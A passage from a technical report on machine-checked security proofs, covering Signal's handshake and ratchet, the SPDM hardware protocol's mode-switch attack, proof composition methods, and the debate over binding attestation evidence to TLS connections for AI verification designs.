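Signal revised the specification in response. The new version states which security properties the primitives need and requires encodings that never overlap. Under it, clients should be able to recognise a last-resort key, and the first message must include the public key in its authenticated data if the encapsulation scheme doesn't tie the secret to that key.

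With these changes, ProVerif proved secrecy and authentication and listed precisely which compromises break them. CryptoVerif proved secrecy and authentication under standard assumptions about Diffie–Hellman and signatures. It also proved that messages stay secret from an attacker who gets a quantum computer later, as long as nobody could forge signatures during the handshake. Bhargavan and colleagues believe this was the first machine-checked post-quantum proof for a protocol in real use.

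Small details of the model had a large effect on the results. An early ProVerif version left out a label that the key derivation function takes as input, and ProVerif reported several attacks that the label prevents. The final models still stop after Alice's first message and don't represent the deletion of one-time keys, so they can't show that the handshake resists replay.

### Sessions and conversations

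Cremers, Jacomme and Naska studied Sesame in *Formal Analysis of Session-Handling in Secure Messaging*. They cloned a phone running the May 2022 version of Signal for Android and let the original phone exchange enough messages to recover. That should have locked the clone out, but the clone could still take part in the conversation.

The ratchet itself worked as intended. But users see a single conversation, which may consist of several sessions, and recovery in one doesn't carry over to the others. Sesame also allowed an old session to become active again. Cremers and colleagues used Tamarin to prove recovery for each session separately, and then to find a trace in which recovery fails for the conversation as a whole. Their fix lets a phone receive late messages on an old session but never send on it again, and they proved in Tamarin that this restores recovery for the conversation.

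To make the analysis manageable, they reduced the handshake to a single step that gives both phones a new secret, and simplified the exchange of Diffie–Hellman values in much the same way. Their attacker can steal session keys but not identity keys. They also designed a warning for Alice, because someone with her identity key could start new sessions in her name, and proved that it never gives a false alarm. Signal promises in its documentation only that sessions recover against an attacker who just listens after the theft, so these findings don't break that promise. They do mean that users had less protection than the proofs about the ratchet suggested.

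### The Double Ratchet with late messages

Earlier machine-checked work on the Double Ratchet either covered only a few messages or left out late delivery. Cheval and colleagues produced the first automated analysis of all the protocol's features for any number of messages. Their attacker can steal any key that a phone stores at the time, including the skipped keys for messages that haven't arrived yet.

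They state forward secrecy as a list of exceptions. If the attacker knows the key to one of Alice's messages, at least one of these must have happened:

- He took that key from Bob's store of skipped keys.
- He took a chain key from the same chain, on either phone, from the same point or earlier.
- He took an earlier root key from either phone.

For the recovery claim, they also assume that Alice has at some point received an honest Diffie–Hellman value from Bob. A root key stolen earlier then no longer helps the attacker, unless he also stole one of the private Diffie–Hellman keys from that exchange. ProVerif proved both claims.

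In October 2025, Signal added another ratchet, meant to resist quantum computers, that runs beside the existing one. Cheval and colleagues let the attacker choose all of the new ratchet's keys, and their proofs still held. The addition therefore can't weaken these guarantees, but the proofs don't show that it adds any protection.

### An empty value as a key

ProVerif found one attack without human help. Signal's specification describes the ratchet in Python, a programming language that represents a missing value with an object called None. Before Bob receives his first message, he has no chain key and no Diffie–Hellman value from Alice, so both are None.

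When a message arrives, Bob compares its Diffie–Hellman value with the one he has stored. If they differ, he updates his root key and gets a proper chain key. If they match, he computes the message key without updating. The specification didn't rule out a message whose Diffie–Hellman value was None. Before the first message, that matches what Bob has stored, so he skips the update and computes the message key from None, which anyone can do. The attacker can therefore write a first message that Bob accepts as Alice's.

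A program that followed the specification exactly and used a hash function that accepts None as a key would have been completely insecure. Cheval and colleagues looked online and found no program with this flaw, mainly because the handshake usually leaves Bob's phone in a slightly different starting state. They reported the problem in February 2024. In November 2025, Signal revised the specification so that key derivation must fail when the chain key is None.

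They say nobody had noticed this before because earlier studies always combined the ratchet with a handshake. Their own comparison lists a few pen-and-paper proofs of the ratchet alone, but those proofs probably used mathematical definitions in which an empty value can't arrive over the network. ProVerif found the attack because the model followed the published Python almost line by line.

### Two flaws between the layers

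The other two flaws were in libsignal, the software library that implements the protocol. ProVerif couldn't have found either directly, because the first depends on Sesame and the second on a detail of the handshake's cryptography, and the model included neither. In both cases, ProVerif produced an attack on a simplified model, and the researchers then read the code to see whether something similar could happen there.

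The first flaw involves a temporary ratchet state that Bob's phone holds briefly just after the handshake, which contains the private half of his signed pre-key. Decrypting Alice's first message replaces this state, and the phone should never save it. While trying to combine PQXDH with the ratchet, Cheval and colleagues removed a check from the handshake to simplify the model. ProVerif then found a trace in which an attacker steals the temporary state from storage. The real protocol has the check, so the trace was not an attack on Signal, but they learned from it what to look for.

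They found that if the first message of a new session failed to decrypt, libsignal followed Sesame's rule and tried Bob's other sessions. If one of those worked, libsignal saved everything, including the temporary state. A network attacker could cause this by mixing parts of two messages. Bob's phone would then keep a copy of the signed pre-key long after it should have deleted it.

The damage was limited. The attacker would have to steal the contents of Bob's phone later and also break Kyber. He could then recompute the secrets only of sessions that had used that pre-key without a one-time pre-key, and only the messages that Alice sent before Bob's first reply were at risk. Signal intends old messages to stay secret if either Kyber or the Diffie–Hellman part holds, so the flaw removed one of two protections. Cheval and colleagues reported it in March 2025, and within a week Signal changed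 libsignal so that it no longer tries other sessions for such a message. Meta fixed WhatsApp's web and Android versions that September.

The second flaw involved replayed handshakes. The proofs about the ratchet assume that every session starts from a different secret. When Cheval and colleagues connected the ratchet to the existing PQXDH model, which has no replay protection, ProVerif found that forward secrecy failed. A replayed handshake gives Bob two sessions with the same starting secret. Bob deletes old keys from one session as he uses it, but the other session still contains what an attacker needs to compute those keys.

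Researchers had known since at least 2017 that such handshakes can be replayed, and libsignal did check for repeats. The ProVerif result showed that a replay could also expose old messages, so the team examined the check and found it incomplete. The attacker would again have to steal keys from Bob's phone later. Only sessions without one-time keys were affected, though a dishonest server could force every session to go without them. This flaw was more serious in one respect, because the attacker wouldn't need to break Kyber.

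Signal corrected the check less than a week after the September 2025 report, and its developers found and closed a related gap in the same update. All three flaws are therefore fixed in Signal's own specification and library. Meta also uses libsignal, but when Cheval and colleagues submitted their paper, they had not heard whether Meta had adopted the replay fix.

### What remains partly proved

The table shows how far the ProVerif results extend beyond the Double Ratchet itself.

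| Model | Forward secrecy | Recovery | Restrictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double Ratchet alone | Proved | Proved | Every session starts from a new secret |
| With encrypted message headers | Proved | Proved in part | For recovery, the attacker can't steal Diffie–Hellman keys |
| With PQXDH | Proved | Proved | One session, no one-time pre-keys, and no theft of Diffie–Hellman or handshake keys |
| With Sesame | Not modelled | Not modelled | |

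Header encryption is meant to hide the order of messages, but the proofs don't cover that. They show only that the extra encryption doesn't harm the other two properties. Cheval and colleagues also didn't model their fix for the stored temporary state. The restrictions in the PQXDH model already exclude the attack that the fix is meant to prevent, so confidence in the fix depends on people having read the code correctly.

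Linker, Sasse and Basin used Tamarin to verify PQ3, the protocol behind Apple's iMessage, in a model that includes both its post-quantum set-up phase and a Signal-style ratchet, so a proof covering both a handshake and a ratchet is possible for at least one design similar to Signal. For Signal itself, Cheval and colleagues believe they have taken ProVerif as far as it can currently go. They observe that the main weaknesses they found were where the handshake, the ratchet and Sesame meet, and that no prover has yet checked a detailed model of all three together.

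## Why do proofs of the parts not add up to a proof of the whole?

SPDM, a standard for computer hardware, has had the kind of whole-protocol analysis that Signal still lacks. Researchers had already proved its modes secure one at a time and expected the combination to be secure too. When they put all the modes into one model, they used Tamarin to find an attack that lets someone without any keys pass as an authenticated partner.

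### Three ways to open a session

Components such as hard drives use the Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM) mainly to authenticate themselves, report signed facts about their firmware (the software built into them), and open encrypted sessions (Alves, Albertini and Simplicio, 2023, *Benchmarking the Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM) for component authentication*). The DMTF, an industry body whose members include Intel, NVIDIA and Google, maintains the standard and a reference implementation called libspdm. NVIDIA's graphics driver for Linux uses libspdm (Yao and Bellock, 2025, *libspdm*), so AI chips in the example design might well produce their evidence using SPDM.

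One component, the requester, starts the exchange, and the responder answers. They can open a session in three modes:

- In *certificate mode*, they agree on a secret by Diffie–Hellman. The responder signs the exchange with a certified key, and the requester signs only if the responder asks for it.
- *Pre-shared public key mode* works in much the same way, but the manufacturer has already given each side the other's public key, so they need no certificates.
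- In *pre-shared key mode*, the manufacturer has installed the same secret key in both. They derive the session's keys from it, and each side proves its identity by showing that it knows the secret.

The first substantial security analysis of SPDM was *Formal Analysis of SPDM* (2023), by Cremers, Dax and Naska. SPDM uses ideas from TLS 1.3 but differs so much that the TLS proofs don't apply to it. The standard doesn't specify which step may follow which, so the researchers worked this out from almost 200 pages of prose. They built four Tamarin models, one for firmware reports and one for each mode. Tamarin proved that firmware reports come from the right component, that the two sides authenticate each other, and that the session secret stays secret. The work took six to seven person-months. Tamarin couldn't process a model with all the modes, and Cremers and colleagues wrote that verifying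 the whole seemed beyond any existing method.

They managed it in their next study, the one with 71 rules and 42 lemmas. In its model, any number of devices can run any number of sessions at once, each in any mode.

### A session that changes mode halfway

An SPDM handshake normally ends with a checksum over the messages so far, computed with what the standard calls a finished key. In certificate mode, this key comes from the Diffie–Hellman secret. The responder will set up such a secret with anybody, so a correct checksum shows only that both sides saw the same messages. In pre-shared key mode, the finished key comes from the installed secret, so a correct checksum also proves who sent it.

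The responder stored the finished key in the same place in both modes and didn't keep track of which mode it was in. An attacker could start a session in certificate mode, without proving any identity, and finish it in pre-shared key mode. The responder would check the attacker's last message against the stored finished key and accept the correct checksum as proof that the attacker knew the pre-shared key. The responder therefore didn't even have aliveness, the weakest guarantee in Lowe's hierarchy, because its supposed partner might never have run the protocol.

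The attack could not appear in the 2023 models because no session in them could start in one mode and end in another. The modelling style also mattered. The new model has a separate rule for each step, which applies whenever the standard allows that step. In a process language like ProVerif's, a modeller would naturally write pre-shared key mode as a single sequence, in which the last message can only follow the first message of the same mode. Cremers and colleagues point out that the attack would not have appeared in such a model. They suggest rechecking other large models for the same problem, including the TLS 1.3 and 5G models described earlier.

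In automatic mode, Tamarin got stuck elsewhere in the search and hadn't found the attack after four hours. The researchers came across it in one branch while working in interactive mode. They then wrote a narrower lemma about a session that changes mode, which let Tamarin find the attack again automatically. Lemmas like this are useful for quickly testing whether a fix works.

The researchers confirmed the attack on libspdm and on a version written in Rust. OSV's *CVE-2023-31127* (2023), an entry in a public database of software flaws, rates it 9.0 out of 10, or critical. The US government's database, NVD, scored it 8.8, according to Aqua Security's *CVE-2023-31127* (2023). The flaw affects only responders that support both modes and require the requester to authenticate. Yao and Bellock mention that the DMTF tests libspdm with random inputs, static analysis and a formal verification tool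 for its C code, and that it has still had two registered vulnerabilities, including this one.

Sources disagree about whether the standard was at fault. NVD's *CVE-2023-31127 Detail* places the flaw in libspdm, where a check that should have failed did not, and not in the SPDM specification. Cremers and colleagues followed the specification step by step and found that it allowed the attack. The DMTF then changed the next version of the standard to require a check of the mode, which suggests that the old text at least left room for the mistake.

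### The fix and its proof

The fix makes the responder record whether a session began with a pre-shared key and reject a final message from the wrong mode. The libspdm code already had a yes-or-no variable for this, but mainly the requester used it. Cremers and colleagues would prefer the responder to store the exact mode, because the variable doesn't distinguish certificate mode from pre-shared public key mode.

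With the fix in the model, Tamarin proved authentication in every mode, the integrity of firmware reports, and the secrecy of the session secret. The proofs hold against a network attacker who can also get false certificates in the names of honest devices. They don't cover forward secrecy, which the 2023 study had proved only for a restricted model. They also rely on one manual argument. The researchers labelled each key in the model with its mode to make Tamarin's search easier. SPDM has no such labels, but the messages that go into its keys always differ between modes, so they concluded that the labels were harmless.

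Cremers and colleagues give a rough comparison of their model with other large Tamarin models, based on the number of rules:

| Protocol | What it protects | Rules in the Tamarin model |
|---|---|---|
| PQ3 | Apple's iMessage | 22 |
| TLS 1.3 | Web connections | 63 |
| WPA2 | Wi-Fi networks | 69 |
| SPDM, separate models (2023) | Hardware components | 29 to 41 each |
| SPDM, all modes together | Hardware components | 71 |

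The difficulty of the search grew faster than the number of rules. The longest proof went from 53 steps to 261, although the new model has fewer than twice as many rules as the largest old model. In practice, the difficulty often grows exponentially with the size of a model.

### Why a proof does not carry over

To combine two protocols in Tamarin, an analyst puts the rules of both into one model. The combined model allows every trace of either protocol, plus new traces that mix steps from both. A lemma proved for one protocol alone doesn't cover these mixed traces. An attack on one protocol remains possible in the combined model, because the model still allows its trace.

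Mixed traces cause trouble even in very small protocols. Blot, Dreier and Lafourcade, in *Formal Analysis of Combinations of Secure Protocols*, used Tamarin to check pairs of published protocols that share keys. In one pair, Alice shares a key with a server that vouches for Bob:

1. In the first protocol, Alice sends out a nonce. The server should reply with her nonce and Bob's name, encrypted with the key it shares with her.
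2. In the second protocol, somebody who claims to be Bob sends Alice a nonce. She encrypts it, together with a nonce of her own and Bob's name, with the same key and sends the result to the server.

Charlie takes Alice's nonce from the first protocol and sends it back to her as Bob's nonce in the second. She encrypts it, and Charlie returns her message as the server's reply in the first. Alice now believes she is talking to Bob, although neither he nor the server has taken part. Each protocol authenticates Bob correctly when it runs alone.

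Blot and colleagues also tested Lowe's repaired version of the Needham–Schroeder protocol. Bob's nonce stays secret when the protocol runs alone, but an attacker can learn it if the same users also run the SPLICE/AS authentication protocol with the same keys. SPLICE/AS is itself flawed, so here a weak protocol endangers a strong one, much as TLS 1.2 endangered TLS 1.3.

### Parts that share no primitives

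Under some conditions, mixed traces provably add no new attacks, so the separate proofs are enough. Ciobâca and Cortier proved this for symbolic models in which the parts use different primitives. For example, if one part only signs and the other only encrypts, neither can do anything useful with a message from the other. Any attack on the combination can then be turned into an attack on one of the parts, even if they share keys.

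Few real protocols meet this condition. SPDM uses hashes, encryption and the same kind of checksum in several modes, and TLS 1.3 also shares primitives between its modes. The usual solution is tagging, in which each part puts its own label inside everything it encrypts, signs or hashes, and rejects anything with a different label. The parts then behave as if they had separate primitives. In the example above, Alice's message would carry the label of the second protocol, so she would reject it in the first. But the theorem helps only if the designers included the labels, and SPDM 1.2 doesn't have them.

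Other symbolic theorems cover protocols that run on top of one another, as when evidence travels over a secure channel. Gondron and Mödersheim proved one that allows the protocols to store state that changes. Cremers and colleagues couldn't use it because it doesn't cover the equations they needed for Diffie–Hellman. SPDM's modes also share keys, stored values and records of past messages, which rules out the general theorems they considered.

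### A key exchange and the protocol that uses the key

In many systems, the parties first agree on a key and then use it to protect data. Canetti, Stoughton and Varia note in *EasyUC* that Blanchet has proved composition theorems for this case that can be used with CryptoVerif. An analyst first proves that the attacker can't distinguish the agreed key from a new random one. The second proof can then start from a random key and ignore how the parties got it. Bhargavan and colleagues took this kind of step by hand to join their three proofs about TLS 1.3.

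The condition fails if the handshake already uses the key. In TLS 1.2, each side encrypts its Finished message with the same key that later protects the data. An attacker who is given either the real key or a random one can try to decrypt that message and see which he has. The key is therefore distinguishable from a random one, even though the attacker can't compute it himself. TLS 1.3 avoids the problem by using separate keys for the handshake and the data.

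These theorems also don't help with modes that run side by side. In SPDM, a proof for pre-shared key mode alone would have shown that the responder shares its session key with the right partner, but this stopped being true once certificate mode was also available. Somebody would still have had to analyse the modes together before applying one of the theorems.

### Replacing a part with an ideal version

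Universal composability (UC) is a stronger approach from computational cryptography. The analyst describes an ideal version of each part, in which a trusted party does the job perfectly. An ideal key exchange, for example, gives Alice and Bob the same random key and tells the attacker only that they have one. A protocol is secure if no observer can distinguish it from its ideal version.

The observer, called the environment, stands for everything else in the world. It chooses the honest parties' inputs, sees their outputs, and works with the attacker throughout. Since the ideal version sends no real messages, the analyst must write a simulator, a program that invents messages for the attacker to see. If the environment still can't tell the real version from the ideal one, the real messages gave the attacker nothing he couldn't have made up himself.

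Canetti and colleagues illustrate this with a small example. Alice and Bob agree on a key by Diffie–Hellman and use it once to hide a message, in what cryptographers call a one-time pad. The proof has two parts:

1. In the real key exchange, the attacker sees *g^x* and *g^y*, and the key is *g^xy*. In the ideal one, the simulator makes up *g^x* and *g^y*, and the key is random. To tell these apart, the environment has to solve the decisional Diffie–Hellman problem, which cryptographers believe is hard.
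2. A one-time pad with an ideal key is perfectly indistinguishable from an ideal messaging service, so no assumption is needed here.

The composition theorem then allows the analyst to replace the ideal key exchange in the second step with the real one:

```
messaging with the real key exchange
    ≈  messaging with the ideal key exchange    (difference ≤ Diffie–Hellman advantage)
    ≈  ideal messaging                          (difference = 0)
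```

The environment's total advantage is at most the sum of the two differences. Nobody has to repeat the proof of the key exchange, because it holds in any environment. Patrignani, Künnemann and colleagues, in *Universal Composability Is Robust Compilation*, describe the guarantee as security that survives composition with other protocols. This would suit an inspecting state, which can't know everything the declaring state's machines will run in ten years.

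The basic theorem applies only if the parts share no keys or state. Real devices often use one long-term signing key for several modes and thousands of sessions. The analyst then has to treat the shared key as a separate part with its own ideal version, or use an extended theorem that allows shared state. The parts must also fit exactly. A handshake that uses its session key early, as in TLS 1.2, can't match an ideal key exchange that gives out an unused key.

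### How much of this a machine has checked

Canetti and colleagues used EasyCrypt to verify both steps of their example and the combination of the two. They had to restrict the general theory by fixing the structure of the parts in advance and having each replacement cover only one copy of a part. They verified the composition theorem only for their example and left a more general version for later. The example also assumes that an attacker can't forge messages between Alice and Bob. Its parts share no state, but the researchers saw no reason the method couldn't be adapted to shared state.

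EasyCrypt didn't check how long the simulator runs, so a person had to, as with reductions. *Mechanized Proofs of Adversarial Complexity and Application to Universal Composability* later added a logic for running times to EasyCrypt and applied it to proofs that use a simulator, but Blanchet and colleagues found this logic hard to use.

Other researchers used a tool called CryptHOL to combine a one-time pad with message authentication in the related theory of constructive cryptography. The designers of ILC, a small programming language for UC, proved its composition theorem on paper and left the connection to a prover for later. Patrignani and colleagues showed that UC corresponds to a property of compilers, so tools for comparing programs can check UC proofs. At first this worked only for perfect security, while real cryptography is secure only against attackers with limited computing power.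 Künnemann, Patrignani and Cecchetti address this harder case in *Computationally Bounded Robust Compilation and Universally Composable Security*, where they call mechanizing UC proofs "notoriously difficult".

All the finished examples above are much smaller than SPDM. The most ambitious plans come from the group behind EasyUC. Boston University's *Towards Mechanized Proofs of Composable Security Properties* lists a special language for writing UC models, a case study on zero-knowledge proofs (which show that a claim is true without revealing why), and a UC model of Signal. The Signal model would be much larger than the Diffie–Hellman example, but it would not itself be a proof.

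### State-separating proofs

State-separating proofs use a similar idea for ordinary security games. The analyst divides a game into packages, which are pieces of code with private variables. A signing package, for example, stores a signing key and offers a procedure that signs messages. The rest of the game can call that procedure but not read the key.

Suppose *R* is the rest of the game, and the signing package has the same two versions as in CryptoVerif: *Real* checks signatures as usual, and *Ideal* also requires that the package signed the message. Because *R* never touches the key, it can count as part of the attacker *A*:

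```
Adv(A, distinguishing R with Real from R with Ideal)
    =  Adv(A combined with R, distinguishing Real from Ideal)
```

The right-hand side is the advantage in the standard game for signatures. The analyst has to do almost no extra work to get the reduction, whereas the reduction for version B required explaining how to run every chip. The same step works for any package, so a long proof becomes a series of replacements. SSProve, the Rocq-based tool mentioned earlier, checks proofs in this style.

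For this to work, each secret must belong to one package, and other packages may use it only through that package's procedures. Signal's identity key, which is used for both signatures and Diffie–Hellman, doesn't fit into a package for either operation alone. SPDM's finished key would also be a problem, since one mode wrote it and another read it. Anyone dividing the responder into one package per mode would have noticed that the packages shared a variable, and might have found the flaw before running a prover.

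### Separate the parts or model everything

Designers can make proofs easier to combine by keeping the parts separate. They give each part its own keys, and when they derive several keys from the same secret, they include a different label in each derivation. Cryptographers call this domain separation. TLS 1.3 does it consistently, and Cremers and colleagues recommend it for SPDM and future standards, including labels in other uses of cryptography.

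Labels in the key derivation wouldn't have prevented the mode switch on their own, because the attacker had obtained the finished key legitimately in certificate mode and the responder used whatever key it had in storage. The stored state has to be separate too. One simple fix Cremers and colleagues considered was to store each mode's keys under different names. The responder would then have found no key for pre-shared key mode and stopped.

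Separation is easy to build into a new design, though the extra keys have to be installed, certified and protected. Adding it later is harder because old and new devices have to keep working together. Separate copies also take up memory, which is a reason to share on small devices. And separation depends on every part respecting it. SPDM lets manufacturers define their own requests with very few restrictions, and the 2023 study warned that a request that reuses the protocol's secrets could undo all the protocol's guarantees.

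The alternative is to model everything at once, which works even if the parts share keys and state. Doing this took Cremers and colleagues another three to four person-months, even though they started from their own earlier models. They couldn't reuse the old proofs because Tamarin can't build a proof out of smaller ones. Once everything was ready, Tamarin proved the main claims in under three hours on a machine with 756 GB of memory, but the preparatory computations took more than an hour to load in a browser. The result is purely symbolic and doesn't cover anything the standard leaves to manufacturers.

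Six years before the SPDM proof, *Towards Modular, Mechanized Proofs of Cryptographic Protocol Security* (Stoughton, 2018) called it unrealistic to prove a complex system secure all at once. The SPDM proof shows that this was too pessimistic for a symbolic model of 71 rules, but SPDM would be only one component of the example design. A sensible compromise is to separate whatever the designers control and put the parts that still share keys or state into one model. Someone then has to check that the parts are really separate, because a variable shared by accident would allow the mixed traces that the separate proofs leave out.

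## Which parts of an AI verification design have already been checked?

Researchers have already used provers to check some of the many existing components that an AI verification design would reuse. The most active work is on how to join the first two parts of the example design, the chip's evidence and the secure channel that carries it to the inspectors. Two recent ProVerif studies found that leading ways of joining them were insecure, and engineers still disagree about how to fix them.

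### Why evidence has to be bound to the connection

Attested TLS lets a client check both who a server is and what it is running. The client checks the server's identity using a TLS certificate, which requires trusting a certificate authority, and checks what the server is running using attestation evidence, which requires trusting the hardware manufacturer. Its main use is in confidential computing, where a customer sends private data to a trusted execution environment (TEE) on somebody else's machine. A TEE is a part of the processor isolated from the rest of the machine, including the owner's operating system.

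Gu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines*, point out that the client can still be exposed when both checks succeed, if the checks are about different machines. The client's connection ends at an attacker's machine, and the attacker shows the client genuine evidence from an honest machine. He then forwards the client's requests to the honest service, so everything seems to work.

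In the example design, version B of the challenge protocol would survive this, since its signature shows that a particular chip ran particular software after the inspector asked. But inspectors would also receive log entries and checkpoints over the connection, and they would wrongly attribute these to the attested chip. The declaring state faces a similar risk when it sends a checkpoint to the jointly trusted machine for re-running, because it gives away its model if the connection ends somewhere else.

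Attestation can happen before, during or after the TLS handshake. The server can prepare evidence beforehand and put it in the certificate, or produce it during the handshake in response to the client's first message. The two sides can also complete an ordinary handshake and then exchange evidence.

### Diversion to a different server

*Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing* (Sardar, Moustafa and Aura, AsiaCCS 2026) analysed Intel's RA-TLS, which attests before the handshake, and TLS-a, which attests during it. TLS-a was a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes the TLS standard. Both protocols send evidence in place of the ordinary certificate, so the client can verify that it has reached a genuine TEE with the right software, but not whose TEE it is.

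A network attacker can divert such a connection to any server that runs the same software in a TEE. An attacker who has compromised a single TEE anywhere can divert everyone's connections to it.

*Formal Analysis of Attested TLS Protocols* (Sardar, 2025) assumes an attacker stronger than an ordinary network attacker. Its model includes weak hash functions and weak Diffie–Hellman groups, and the attacker can obtain the server's long-term key, its short-lived TLS key or the hardware's attestation key. ProVerif proved that evidence can't be forged in either protocol, with exceptions for such compromises. It proved freshness only for TLS-a, because in the other protocol the server prepares evidence in advance and can't include the client's nonce. Both protocols failed server authentication and every check that the evidence belongs to the connection.

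The fix is to keep the ordinary certificate and add evidence to it. Sardar (2025), in *Identity Crisis in Attested TLS for Confidential Computing*, notes that this is awkward within the handshake, because the TLS message that proves possession of a key has no room for a second signature. He and his colleagues tested five workarounds in ProVerif. All five restored server authentication, but only one tied the evidence to the connection's Diffie–Hellman secret, and none tied it to the key that encrypts the application's data.

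Diversion would let one compliant data hall answer inspectors' checks for all the others. *TEE Anchor* (2026) offers a different defence, in which the evidence also proves which organisation owns the machine. It argues that diversion is then harmless because the connection can only reach an organisation trusted not to attack its own hardware. That may satisfy a cloud customer, but it doesn't help an inspecting state, which suspects the machines' owner.

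### Relay attacks on seven bindings

The second study, *Intra-handshake.fail (CVE-2026-33697)* (Sardar, Dubeyko and Jacquet, 2026), was accepted at the ESORICS conference. It starts from a model in which diversion is already prevented and examines whether relay attacks, in which an attacker passes off one machine's evidence as another's, are still possible.

A TEE lets the software inside it choose the contents of one field in the signed evidence. Designers can use this field to tie the evidence to a connection. The researchers tried four values:

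- the nonce in the client's first TLS message
- a separate nonce for attestation
- an early exporter, which is a value computed from the client's first message
- the server's public key.

They also tried three combinations of these. The claim they tested is a correspondence between the client's view and the server's:

```
Client accepts evidence ev with secret x  ∧  Server issues ev with secret y
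      →   x = y
```

The claim has three levels, depending on which secret *x* and *y* stand for:

| Level | Secret | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Diffie–Hellman secret *g^xy* | Both sides' Diffie–Hellman values |
| 2 | Client's handshake key | *g^xy* and both sides' first messages |
| 3 | Client's application key | *g^xy* and all messages up to the server's Finished message |

Each level implies the one before it, because two parties can compute the same later key only if they agree on everything that went into it. Level 3 is the one that matters for private data, because the client uses its handshake key only for its own Finished message, and the application key protects everything confidential.

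Sardar (2026) reports in *Relay Attacks in Intra-handshake Attestation for Confidential Agentic AI Systems* that all seven bindings failed even level 1. A nonce is not secret, so an attacker can pass it to an honest machine and receive genuine evidence containing it. The early exporter fails for much the same reason, since it depends only on the client's message. A binding to the server's public key holds as long as the private key stays inside the TEE. If an attacker gets a copy of the private key, they can complete the handshake themselves, and the evidence will still match the server's public key.

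The researchers designed a better binding that reaches level 2 within the handshake, but they doubt that level 3 is possible there. In TLS, the application key depends on all the server's handshake messages, including the one that carries the evidence. To reach level 3, the evidence would have to contain a value computed from itself.

They therefore recommend attestation after the handshake, which avoids the circularity:

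1. The client and server complete an ordinary TLS handshake, in which the server proves its identity with its certificate.
2. The client sends a request over the connection with a new random value.
3. The server's TEE produces evidence that covers this value and a secret derived from the finished connection.
4. The server returns the evidence with its certificate, a signature and a checksum, and the client checks them all.

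An attacker in the middle has separate connections to the client and the honest machine. These connections have different secrets, so evidence made for one doesn't match the other. However, in the abstract of an April 2026 talk, Sardar said the formal analysis of this design was still under way. ProVerif found the flaws in the alternatives before anyone published a complete proof of this design.

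### The case for attesting during the handshake

Sheffer, Mihalcea and colleagues (2026), in *Using Attestation in Transport Layer Security (TLS) and Datagram Transport Layer Security*, defend attestation during the handshake. Their August draft uses a binding that isn't among the seven. It combines the server's public key with a hash of both sides' first messages, which contain new nonces and Diffie–Hellman values from each side. An attacker in the middle takes part in two handshakes with different hashes. They conclude that the binding resists relay attacks as well as a binding made after the handshake does, and that the hash only needs to be unique, not secret.

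Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues (2026), in *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful*, reply that it can't prevent relay attacks because it contains no shared secret. Their paper is also a draft, which the finders submitted as individuals and the IETF has not adopted.

The disagreement seems to depend on what runs inside the TEE. If the TEE performs the handshake itself, the argument from uniqueness looks sound. But Sheffer and colleagues also allow the TLS software to run outside the TEE and pass it a value to sign. They acknowledge that a compromised host could then use the TEE as a signing service. They respond that the TEE checks that the public key in the value matches its private key, which they assume never leaves the TEE. If the private key has leaked, the check still succeeds but no longer protects the client.

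Sardar and colleagues argue that ordinary software inside the TEE usually generates the TLS key, so poor randomness or a cloned virtual machine could expose it. They mention that some AMD processors had a flaw that made them return insufficiently random values while reporting success. Sheffer and colleagues hold that the platform is responsible for protecting the key, and they leave how to guarantee this outside the scope of their draft. Like Needham and Lowe, the two groups are largely judging a protocol against different attackers.

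An inspecting state should assume the stronger one, because the declaring state operates the hosts and may also have installed the keys. It should also insist that all of TLS runs inside the TEE. A host that can get any value signed could supply the secret from a finished connection as easily as a hash from the handshake, so attesting later wouldn't help by itself.

The flaw's severity is also disputed. The public entry CVE-2026-33697 rates the flaw in Cocos AI, a platform for computing on private data, 7.5 out of 10. Cocos AI's *TLS and TEEs* acknowledges the finding. The finders first reported it in October 2025, and they say several IETF participants reproduced it independently. An earlier security review of Meta's system by the firm Trail of Bits, which didn't use formal methods, had missed the relay problem.

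By September 2026 the finders' list had grown to fourteen published entries, but three describe the same Cocos AI flaw, and another concerns a failure to detect substituted software, which has no obvious connection to when the evidence is sent. The finders also note that known attacks on TEE hardware have lower severity scores, and infer that attested TLS is among the weakest parts of confidential computing. But the scoring system gives flaws a lower score if they require physical access, and a declaring state has that access. In *The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real*, Van Lare (2026), who works for the vendor Anjuna, calls the problem genuine but limited to one way of binding evidence to a connection. Anjuna says its own product already avoids the problem.

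The third dispute is about the practical tradeoffs of putting attestation in the handshake. Doing so means applications don't have to change, and the client knows everything about the server as soon as the connection opens. The finders answer that evidence goes stale, so long connections need new evidence later anyway, and a second mechanism in the handshake only adds complexity. This argument has some force for AI verification, since a training run can last for months. Sheffer and colleagues themselves list several options for renewing evidence, including reconnecting.

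One objection to an earlier version of the rival proposal, raised in a draft submitted to the IETF in January 2026, was that it changed how TLS derives its keys. That would have put most existing proofs of TLS 1.3 in doubt. The August version computes its binding separately and leaves the key derivation unchanged, though Sheffer and colleagues say formal validation is "still required". Nathanael Ritz (2026) was working on a formal model of their binding in June but had not yet reported a result.

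The finders' campaign has had an effect. In July 2026, TLS-a was withdrawn and an industry consortium's test implementation was archived. In September, Privasys, another vendor, moved to attestation after the handshake. The finders said that month that implementations by Edgeless Systems and Meta were still vulnerable.

The IETF hasn't chosen between the two timings. At a November 2025 meeting of its working group on attestation, recorded in IETF's *SEAT*, the responsible director said that nothing was excluded. Sardar and Tirumaleswar Reddy (2026) asked the group in March to adopt attestation after the handshake, while a proposal from July, IETF's *SEAT Architecture*, covers both timings. The camps overlap, because Sheffer, Mihalcea and Fossati helped write the first draft for attestation after the handshake. As of mid-September 2026, both proposals were still drafts.

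### Newer designs that bind evidence to a session

TLSLatch, a system from Gu and colleagues, takes a different approach. Its evidence covers the server's Diffie–Hellman value for the current connection, and the client's machine holds back outgoing data until it has checked that evidence. It requires no changes to applications or TLS software. For small requests, it took 57% to 66% less time than a design that runs one encrypted connection inside another.

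They also describe two sufficient ways for an attacker to substitute his own machine. In both, he needs whatever credential identifies the service. He can combine it with a genuine TEE that the client accepts, or with a copy of the secret that the evidence vouches for:

```
credential ∧ accepted TEE                         →  substitution
credential ∧ ordinary machine ∧ copied secret     →  substitution
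```

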